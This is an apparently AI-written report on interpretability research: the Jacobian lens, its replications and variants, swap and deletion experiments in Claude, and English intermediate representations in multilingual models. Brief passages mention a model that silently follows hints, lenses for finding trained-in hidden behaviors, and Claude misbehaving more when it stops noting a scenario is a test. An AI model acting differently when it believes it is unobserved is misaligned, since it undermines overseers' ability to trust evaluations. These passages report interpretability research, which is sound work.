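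It is still a little surprising that this works, because a model could store "basketball" at layer 20 in a form unrelated to the one it uses for saying the word. Nanda's best guess is that many parts of the model write and read the concept, which works better if they all use the same direction. In at least some contexts, the model goes on to say the word, which pulls the shared direction toward the one for output. If this is right, the lens should work best for concepts that the model uses in many ways, and worse for a concept that one component writes and only one other reads.

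### Why a Jacobian should beat regression

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The prompts were multi-hop questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and passages that evoke a concept without naming it. A later test on similar prompts included "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", with the intermediate concept "Mars", and a passage about someone whom strangers photograph in the grocery store, with the concept "fame". The usual score, pass@$k$, is the share of prompts on which the concept appears among the lens's top $k$ tokens.

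Nanda finds the comparison persuasive and concludes that the Jacobian lens finds such concepts better than the logit lens does, and much better than the tuned lens, which tends to give the model's final answer instead.

Nanda explains the difference between regression and Jacobians, which both approximate the later layers with a matrix. A regression finds what the final layer usually contains when an activation represents basketball, including whatever later layers tend to compute from basketball and anything else that tends to occur alongside it. A Jacobian measures how the final layer changes when the basketball signal gets very slightly stronger. Such a small change doesn't trigger the further computation that a strong signal would, so the readout stays closer to what the activation already contains.

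The three-token model from the previous section helps test this explanation. Its later layers turn every vector in the same way, so the Jacobian is the same everywhere and the lens gives "cat", as the tuned lens does. We therefore can't use a Jacobian to distinguish a change of coordinates from a reasoning step that is the same in every context. But real reasoning steps usually depend on the prompt. A model should go from "dog" to "cat" when someone asks what the dog chases, but not when someone asks what is barking. Across many prompts, adding a little "dog" to the vector mostly makes the model more likely to say "dog", and the average preserves that effect. The averaging seems to matter as much as the tiny size of the change.

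Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical account that at first appears to contradict Nanda's. Suppose the average future output is a function $f$ of the activation $h$, and activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). A result called Stein's lemma then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

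The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the matrix that a least-squares regression would find. Under these assumptions the two methods are the same, so the difference Nanda tries to explain would not arise.

The assumptions fail in practice. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A model's future output also depends on the activations at other positions, which are correlated with $h$. A regression on $h$ alone attributes their effects to $h$, whereas a Jacobian holds them fixed. This is close to Nanda's point about correlated concepts, so Nanda's explanation of why the methods disagree is compatible with Yan and colleagues' account of when they would agree.

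Ostrow and colleagues have a more basic worry. An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and in four open models they found that it didn't. They therefore worked out which directions survive the averaging. For an input direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the lens's response is

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect on the output. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ measures how similar the effect is at different later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how similar it is in different contexts. A direction with an effect of 3, a position score of 1 and a context score of 0.1 has a response of 0.3. A direction with an effect of 1 and scores of 0.9 on both has a response of 0.81.

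So the lens favors steady concepts, such as the topic of a document, over ones that change from word to word, such as parts of speech. It tends to miss a concept whose effect reverses between contexts, even if the model relies on it heavily. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens favors can account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variation in activations, so a strong reading isn't evidence that the readout covers most of what the activation contains.

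### A replication that mostly worked

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipped the first four positions, and measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last. They also had to write new test questions, because Qwen couldn't answer some kinds of question that Claude could.

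The results for other languages and for misspelled words replicated. Nanda counts the test on passages that evoke a concept as a success despite its poor scores, because it accepted only one word as correct and related words ranked much higher than others. The multi-hop result was weak. Many of the questions Qwen could answer involved closely linked pairs such as France and Paris, which makes it hard to separate the intermediate step from the answer. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. This may be due to a mistake in the replication or a less capable model, but the experiments don't show which.

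Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to return some that aren't there, since an average over ordinary text is a crude way to find a direction. Nanda would therefore use the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behavior and other methods to confirm them, and would like to see more data on false positives. A little comes from a later test, which applied a released lens to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behavior on new data, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. This lead was too small to pass the threshold set in advance. On control inputs without the behavior, the lens scored 0.591, which the tester considered no better than chance.

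### A replication on GPT-2 that failed

Another replication used the two smallest GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens almost everywhere. One measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction for the next token, on 60 prompts. In the smaller model, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. In the larger model, the Jacobian lens did about as well as the logit lens at one of 23 layers and worse at the rest.

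The first lens was fitted on only 30 sequences of text, but refitting it on 150 changed little. Since Nanda found that ten prompts are nearly enough for larger models, the size of the fitting set is probably not the main problem. The choice of positions mattered much more. Skipping the first 16 positions improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens.

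This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens predicts GPT-2's next token poorly, but the original claim was about intermediate concepts. A lens that returned "Mars" in the middle of a question whose answer is "red" would fail this test, even though its designers wanted that behavior. GPT-2 is also a favorable case for the logit lens, and models this small may do little multi-step reasoning for any lens to find.

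The replication revealed another problem with the measure. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well without using the activation. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but this version returned only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces.

A second measure, closer to the lens's purpose, compared how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places later. In the smaller GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse at every distance by 8 to 9 nats, giving the correct token a probability thousands of times lower. In the larger model, the gap grew from about 5 nats at one place ahead to more than 7 at five. This counts against the lens as a forecast of what GPT-2 will say. However, most of the next five words in any text are ordinary connecting words, and the test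 doesn't single out words that name a concept the model has already worked out. A fairer test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer and whose intermediate steps are known, if there are enough of them.

### Noise, odd words and missing relations

The Jacobian lens works poorly in early layers, where its readouts are noisy and hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts its useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In open models, the top tokens in early layers include rows of asterisks, fragments such as "euw" and "zinho", and the Chinese word for "locking" on prompts unrelated to locks.

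This may be because early layers don't yet contain any concept that the model could put into words, or because they contain concepts that the lens fails to read. Yan and colleagues provide some support for the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, they measured the error from treating the later layers as linear and the error from activations not being Gaussian. Both were largest in early layers and shrank toward the output. The lens is therefore likely to fail in early layers even if they contain such concepts, though these measurements can't show that they do.

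Even when every word in the readout is correct, the readout also doesn't show how the words relate, because the lens scores each token separately. If a model reads that a dog chased a cat, the readout might contain "dog", "cat" and "chase", but the same words would fit a story in which the cat chased the dog. The model may well represent who did what, but the readout doesn't include that information. A person reading the list will usually assume the most natural relation, and can't tell from the readout whether that guess is wrong.

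### Repairs to the averaging

The attempts to improve the lens all keep one matrix per layer but estimate it differently. Yan and colleagues began by measuring how strongly each position affects each later one. A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs joined a position to itself or to a close neighbor. Others involved a few positions that affect much of the later text or collect information from much of the earlier text. Yan and colleagues reasoned that the remaining pairs mostly add noise to the average.

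They therefore built a lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs. To score a lens, they count the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appears in the top ten tokens.

| Prompts | Original lens | Strongest 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Evoked concepts | 4.70 | 6.36 |
| Multi-hop questions | 16.58 | 16.35 |
| Other languages | 40.07 | 48.40 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 17.36 |
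| Poetry | 19.54 | 21.13 |
| Misspellings | 14.40 | 19.03 |
| Average | 18.71 | 22.14 |

The average rose by about 18%, but scores on multi-hop questions, the clearest case of reasoning through an unstated step, didn't improve. Keeping only the strongest 1% of pairs gave an average of 16.45, worse than the original. A lens also scores higher if it shows the concept in more places, whether or not the concept is relevant there, so it would help to know how often unrelated words appear.

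The R-lens changes the backward pass instead. Its developers suspected that errors build up as gradients pass back through many layers, so they borrowed three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The first rule concerns normalisation, which divides a vector by its size. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the true Jacobian of this step maps the vector's own direction to zero. The R-lens treats the size as a fixed number, so that direction is no longer mapped to zero.

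The second rule does the same for the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. The R-lens holds that factor fixed. The third rule applies where the model multiplies two signals, $g$ and $u$. Multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives $gu + ug$, which counts the product twice, so the R-lens halves each term. These rules change only the matrix that the lens uses to summarise the model's computation, not the computation itself.

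The R-lens did no better than the Jacobian lens on the smallest models its developers tested. On all the others, it ranked the intermediate concept in the top ten more often, and its advantage grew with model size. It also found concepts at much earlier layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens returned "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not return it until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

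The developers conclude that early layers contain concepts that the Jacobian lens misses. That may be right, but examples like these have another possible explanation. "Sushi" is so closely tied to "Japan" that the lens's matrix, which summarises all the later layers, could be making the connection even if the model had not looked up "Japan" by layer 2. Reading the bare token embedding of "sushi" through the same matrix would be a useful check.

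*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses for eight models, makes such checks fairly easy because it contains a Jacobian lens and an R-lens for each model, both made from the same 25 prompts. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with about 280 billion parameters. The collection also shows that, for this model and one other, the developers tried several versions of the rules and released the one that gave the best readouts. Some of the measured advantage could come from that selection.

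### The J++ lens

The J++ lens, from October 2026, combines the R-lens's backward pass with a more selective average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions have very noisy gradients, which spoil an average that weights all positions equally. Their method sorts the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then adds these together with learned weights:

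$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. A final filter removes tokens that keep appearing without good reason. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens across their tests.

This loses one advantage of the original, which needed no labels. The weights are learned from tasks with a known intermediate step, such as the question "How many chambers are in the organ that pumps blood?" Training therefore favors clusters that return words like "heart" on such questions. Good results on similar questions partly reflect that training, so a different kind of task is a better test.

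*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares a model's weights before and after someone trained a hidden behavior into it, finds the main directions of change, and uses lenses to translate them into tokens. It scores each lens by how highly a word that names the behavior ranks. On Qwen3.5-4B, the J++ lens ranked the word higher than the logit lens in all 12 settings and higher than the Jacobian lens in 11. It placed the word among the first ten tokens in 11 settings. Results were mixed when the study translated differences in activations instead of weights. The tasks used to train the J++ lens had nothing to do with hidden behaviors, so practice on similar questions alone doesn't explain the improvement on weights, but the evidence so far comes from one small model.

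---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use page S4. According to the researcher's note, the tool marked that paper "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it at another address, which appears to cover every copy. I wrote the section from the other pages, so it omits three items in your brief: the doubled KL divergence under ablation, the three-lens comparison of next-token agreement, and the finding about the tuned lens's bias term, which the previous section already reports from S4. Earlier sections cite S4 too. Could you check whether that use is allowed?

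## Swapping and deleting word directions in Claude to test what they do

The Jacobian lens may return "spider" for a question about an animal that spins webs even if no later layer uses that information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the July paper for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Gurnee and colleagues tested for it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by swapping or deleting the directions of particular words in Claude's activations and checking whether its answers changed accordingly. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

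### Exchanging one word for another

Apart from normalisation, the lens scores a token by the inner product of the activation with the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues call this row the token's J-lens vector.

To replace "spider" with "ant", let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the source word, $v_s$, and the target word, $v_t$. The swap is

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

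where $V^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges those amounts.

Suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ is the vector for "spider", $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ is the vector for "ant", and the activation is $h = (2, 0.4, 3)$. Only $v_t$ has a nonzero second entry, so its coefficient is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. This contributes 0.3 to the first entry and leaves 1.7 for $v_s$, so $c = (1.7, 0.5)$. Swapping the coefficients gives $(0.5, 1.7)$ and changes the activation to $(1.52, 1.36, 3)$. The third entry stays the same because both vectors are zero there. The inner product with $v_s$ falls from 2 to 1.52, and the inner product with $v_t$ rises from 1.52 to 2.

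Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position across a band of middle layers while Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer changed from 8 to 6. They also swapped a rhyme that Claude had planned but not yet written. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude normally ends the couplet with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

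A larger test used 50 two-hop questions, which require working out an unstated fact to reach the answer. The researchers picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept, and counted a swap as successful only if Claude's top prediction became the answer that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

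Swaps worked less often in all three models when they used directions from the logit lens or tuned lens instead of the Jacobian lens. On two-hop questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as deleting the vector from either of the other lenses. Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token, so a lens's accuracy at prediction is a poor guide to whether Claude computes with its directions.

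In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) also made similar swaps in open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for whole phrases such as "black hole". The swaps shifted the models' answers toward those that fitted the new phrase.

### Whether the swap smuggles in the answer

A swap could change the model's answer without changing any reasoning. The J-lens vector for "spider" might point slightly toward "8", and the one for "ant" slightly toward "6". Swapping them would then directly raise the probability of "6", even if no later layer retrieved the number of legs an ant has.

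To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself over different ranges of layers. If swapping in "ant" worked only because its vector contained some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, the concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This fits a model that identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

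Nanda discusses a subtler version of the objection in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might never work out "France". It could instead get "Paris" by adding a general French direction, which "champagne" suggests, to a direction for capital cities. Nanda finds this unlikely for Claude. If it were happening, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers, but in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step (here, France) worked much better than swapping the answer. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the timing argument has to be checked again for each model. Even in Sonnet, the timing result is a median, so some successful swaps may still have come from smuggled answers.

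An arithmetic example gives stronger evidence. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude works out 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced the vector for 42 with the vector for 63, the probability of 70 (63 + 7) rose substantially. When they replaced the vector for 21 with the one for 63, the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7) rose instead. If the vector for 63 simply contained an answer, it should have raised the probability of the same answer both times.

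In a related test on Opus 4.5, the researchers used the difference between average activations for two values of an intermediate result, rather than J-lens vectors, and added it at one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer at about 71% of the way through the model, changing 42 at about 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown the three numbers appearing in the same order at about the same depths.

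### One swap for many questions

If many parts of the model read the same vector for "France", a single swap should change the answers to many questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues replaced that vector with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic notes that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit could have changed at most one answer. The "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of human conscious access, in which information becomes available for report and reasoning once many brain systems can read it. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

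The full test gave less clear results. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve pairs of words for each question. Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials overall. They succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words.

Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. A doubled swap pushes the two values past where a simple exchange would leave them. In the three-dimensional example, it would leave −0.7 of "spider" and 2.9 of "ant".

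When a swap failed, Claude usually still gave the correct answer for the original word. Swaps failed most often when the original word's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the edit, and number words had the weakest presence. Claude may compute with small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number tokens. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In the arithmetic example, swapping the computed results had an effect, but swapping 4 or 17, which appear in the prompt, had almost none.

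The country results are good evidence that several computations share one representation, but they don't show that every concept works this way. The France example comes from the category where swaps succeeded most often.

### The J-space and the remainder

A successful swap doesn't show that J-lens vectors are special, because Claude might also represent "spider" along other directions, and editing those might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues needed to split a vector into the part that J-lens vectors account for and the rest.

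They could build almost any activation from an unlimited number of J-lens vectors, so they set a limit. The J-space at a layer is the set of all points of the form

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k,$$

where $S$ is a choice of tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and subtracting it leaves the remainder. In the example above, with both words allowed, the component is (2, 0.4, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, 3). For real activations, an algorithm called gradient pursuit finds an approximate component by choosing vectors greedily.

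As the explainer *J-Space* (2026) notes, the J-space is not a vector space, despite its name. Adding two points that each use 25 different words can give a point that needs 50.

The researchers then obtained concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 J-lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. To compare this part with the remainder, they asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to swap in a different item using each part, with edits of equal size.

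| Direction of the swap | New item reached Claude's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The words' own J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

They also repeated the remainder swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into the J-space. The swap's success rate fell to zero.

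Naming an item is a favorable test for the J-space, because the lens finds directions by their effect on what the model will say. Making the edits equal in size also favored the J-space, because a component with 6–7% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the full vector. The test therefore measures each part's effect at a given strength, not its contribution at its natural size.

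Two-hop questions are a better test because Claude never outputs the intermediate concept. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space component of the resulting vector typically held 10–15% of its variance. Across 90 questions, swapping this component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping J-lens vectors directly. Swapping the rest of the vector changed the answer as intended in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the concept's J-space coordinates were held fixed.

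This is strong evidence that Claude relies mostly on the J-space component to answer these questions. However, in the test that gave the 6% figure, holding the coordinates fixed also kept the original concept in the J-space, so later layers received conflicting information. The result therefore shows that Claude's answer mostly follows the J-space when it conflicts with the remainder, but it doesn't show that the remainder has no effect when the two agree.

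The remainder may also matter for behavior that the model can't report. In a forum comment, Pranav Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors the same way in Llama-70B, an open model. When Viswanath added the part outside the J-space, the model denied that anyone had inserted a thought, but the insertion still had causal effects.

### Tasks that don't use the words

Swapping the relevant word's direction leaves Claude's performance on some tasks unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one at the tokens of the question that followed. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could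 still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so seeing the word there didn't indicate which tasks depended on it.

The swap didn't change the passage's own tokens, so Claude may have used them to continue in Spanish. But it had the same tokens when it named an author, and its answer then followed the swap. The tasks evidently use the information differently, though this experiment doesn't establish exactly where each gets it.

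In another experiment, Claude read text with lines of a fixed width. When it only had to continue the text, it broke the lines at about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When Claude had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The same swap did not move the line breaks. Claude evidently had the count in some form in all eleven passages, but used its J-space only when it had to report the count or do something further with it.

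A word can also appear in the J-space without describing the text. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens readout. A probe for the programming language, built from the part of the activation outside the J-space, barely changed, though it responded strongly to real Python. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capitalization. A reader who sees "python" in the readout therefore can't tell whether Claude has recognized the language or is following an instruction to imagine it.

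The effect of deleting a word can depend on the layer. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked Claude to name either the country or one that the sentence was *not* about. Deleting "France" from the earlier middle layers barely affected how well Claude named the country, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Deleting "France" from later layers made Claude less likely to say it in either case. An experimenter who tested only the first question in the earlier layers would have wrongly concluded that the word did nothing there.

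### Deleting the ten strongest words

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position and ran Claude on fourteen tasks. They tried three strengths of deletion, each covering a different number of layers. They left in place any direction whose token was among the unedited model's ten most likely outputs at that position, so that the deletion wouldn't simply prevent Claude from giving its answer.

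| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change, even at the highest strength | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), odd-one-out, finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging grammaticality (CoLA) |
| Scores fell well below those of unedited Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translation, writing sonnets |
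| Much smaller loss with written working than without it | Math word problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero at the highest strength, but most of Claude's next-token predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. The researchers conclude that Claude needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for more automatic processing. The math results fit this conclusion, since writing down the intermediate steps would reduce the need to hold them in the J-space.

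But the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In all five tasks where Claude's performance survived the deletion, it could choose a label or option, or copy words from the text, while in all seven where performance fell sharply, it had to produce its own words. Lost reasoning doesn't easily explain the drop in trivia, which often takes only a single remembered fact, because the paper elsewhere counts one-step recall as automatic. The deletion might therefore have damaged Claude's ability to find words as well as its ability to reason. Trouble finding words can't be the whole explanation, since performance held up fairly well on math problems with written working, which also required Claude to produce text. Giving Claude the same two-hop and trivia questions in both multiple-choice and open form would help separate the two effects.

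Nanda has a related concern that when a model writes a long text, deleting the direction for a word may simply stop the model from writing that word, which then changes everything it writes afterward. In one experiment, deleting the directions for words such as "fictional" made Claude less likely to mention that a scenario was a test, and more likely to misbehave. Nanda suggests that banning the words from the output might have had a similar effect, but still expects part of the result to be real, because Claude had behaved well in the original runs even when it didn't mention a test.

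This concern hardly applies to the two-hop swaps, where the researchers looked only at the next token. It applies more to summaries and sonnets, where each word affects the ones that follow. A useful control would be to block the same words only at the output, leave the middle layers unchanged, and compare the results.

### What a small share of the variance means

To estimate how many words are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed an activation from J-lens vectors, adding more until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The typical number was close to zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle layers. With that many vectors, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

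*J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or 10% of its information. Variance measures how much a quantity changes, which can differ greatly from how much it affects the output. Suppose an activation has two independent entries. One has a standard deviation of 10, and no later layer uses it. The other has a standard deviation of 1 and determines the answer. The second entry accounts for about 1% of the variance (1/101) but all of the effect on the output.

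Claude's later layers respond unusually strongly to J-lens vectors. In the middle of the model, a feed-forward block's output was about ten times as large for a typical J-lens vector as for a random direction of the same length. This helps explain how a small J-lens component can change an answer. Part of the difference is expected, however, because J-lens vectors come from the average Jacobian, which favors directions that later layers amplify.

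The researchers examined directions from a sparse autoencoder, excluding those that mainly triggered the next output token, and found that at most about 15% aligned closely with the J-space. Many of the others tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. But what lies outside the J-space can also include ideas that have no single-token name, including some that a person would want to know about. So the J-space's small share doesn't mean that the other 90% is all low-level processing, or that it matters more.

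## English words inside models that answer in other languages

Given a prompt to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, Llama 2 answers 花. But the logit lens returns the English word "flower" from the model's middle layers, even though "flower" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found this pattern across several tasks and languages in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. Researchers still disagree about whether this means the model thinks in English.

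### What Wendler and colleagues measured

The Llama 2 models have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. English makes up about 90% of their training text and Chinese only 0.13%, which still comes to 2.6 billion tokens.

Wendler and colleagues gave the models three tasks. The translation prompt showed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word without one. In the repetition task, the model had to copy a Chinese word. In the fill-in task, it had to supply the missing word in a Chinese sentence such as "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". Each prompt had one obvious answer, so the researchers could track two probabilities through the layers, one for the correct Chinese word and one for its English translation. They used Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. For French, German and Russian, where many words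 take several tokens, they added the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word.

In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it and shot up in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in all three model sizes and in Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

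Copying Chinese was an exception, because the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian. Their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers in the copying task, even though only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token.

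Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 works in "concepts that are biased toward English", not that it thinks in English. They measured how closely activations line up with token vectors in general, on a scale where a typical token vector scores 100%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, activations stayed at about 20% until layer 70, while English words scored higher than Chinese ones, and rose to about 30% as Chinese words overtook them. Much of the activation therefore pointed in directions that hardly affect any token's score, so the logit lens can't detect it.

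### Three activations with the same top word

The word "flower" could appear for at least three reasons. The model might produce the English word and then translate it. It might represent the concept of a flower in a form that isn't specific to any language but is closest to the English token. Or the activation might not favor English at all, and "flower" might score highest because of how the token vectors are arranged.

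Nanda raises the last possibility in the 2026 review of Anthropic's work. The English and Chinese tokens for a concept probably have similar vectors that differ mainly by language. If English tokens have slightly longer vectors, perhaps because they are more common, they will get higher scores. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a set of course notes, similarly objects that training mostly on English may have produced an unembedding matrix that favors English tokens for any activation.

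A two-dimensional example shows why the logit lens can't settle this. The first entry of each vector represents the concept "flower", and the second represents language, with positive values for English and negative values for Chinese.

| Explanation | Activation | Vector for "flower" | Vector for 花 | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word, translated later | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 9 and 1 |
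| Concept that leans toward English | (5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| Neutral concept, longer English vector | (5, 0) | (1.2, 1.2) | (1, −1) | 6 and 5 |

"Flower" ranks first in every row, and its lead is the same in the last two. Cosine similarity would distinguish those two rows, because it gives a tie when the vectors differ only in length. But even these explanations overlap. Wendler and colleagues, in their own sketch, suppose that English token vectors have a stronger concept component than Chinese ones, which is partly a claim about the vocabulary.

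### Whether common words have an advantage

Small differences in the length of token vectors could matter. In the largest Llama 2, these vectors have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. If a Chinese token of average length scores 20, an English token at the same angle but one standard deviation longer would score about 23, and softmax would make it about 20 times as likely as the Chinese token.

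Whether common tokens have longer vectors is less clear. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined a small model, OLMo-1B, early in training and found that vector length increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer vectors. Testing Nanda's explanation therefore requires directly measuring the vector lengths of the English and Chinese words being compared.

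A token's frequency can also affect its score through the direction of its output vector. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) finds that output vectors encode a token's average probability along a shared direction, so an activation that points in that direction raises the scores of common tokens. But for English words, this effect would raise the score of "house" as well as "flower", and it would raise the score of "the" most.

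The English words that appear in the middle layers are mostly nouns and verbs. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English translation appeared in intermediate layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the French nouns, but no English translation appeared before "du" and "le". For Mandarin, the share of words whose English translation appeared ranged from 71% in Gemma-2-27B to 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages.

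So a general preference for common words can't explain why the right English noun appears. The activation must contain some information about flowers, but the arrangement of the token vectors could still determine whether the lens outputs "flower" or 花.

### Moving activations between languages

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, gives causal evidence. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B on two prompts, one to translate "book" from German into Italian and the other to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second.

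| Layer of the copy | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

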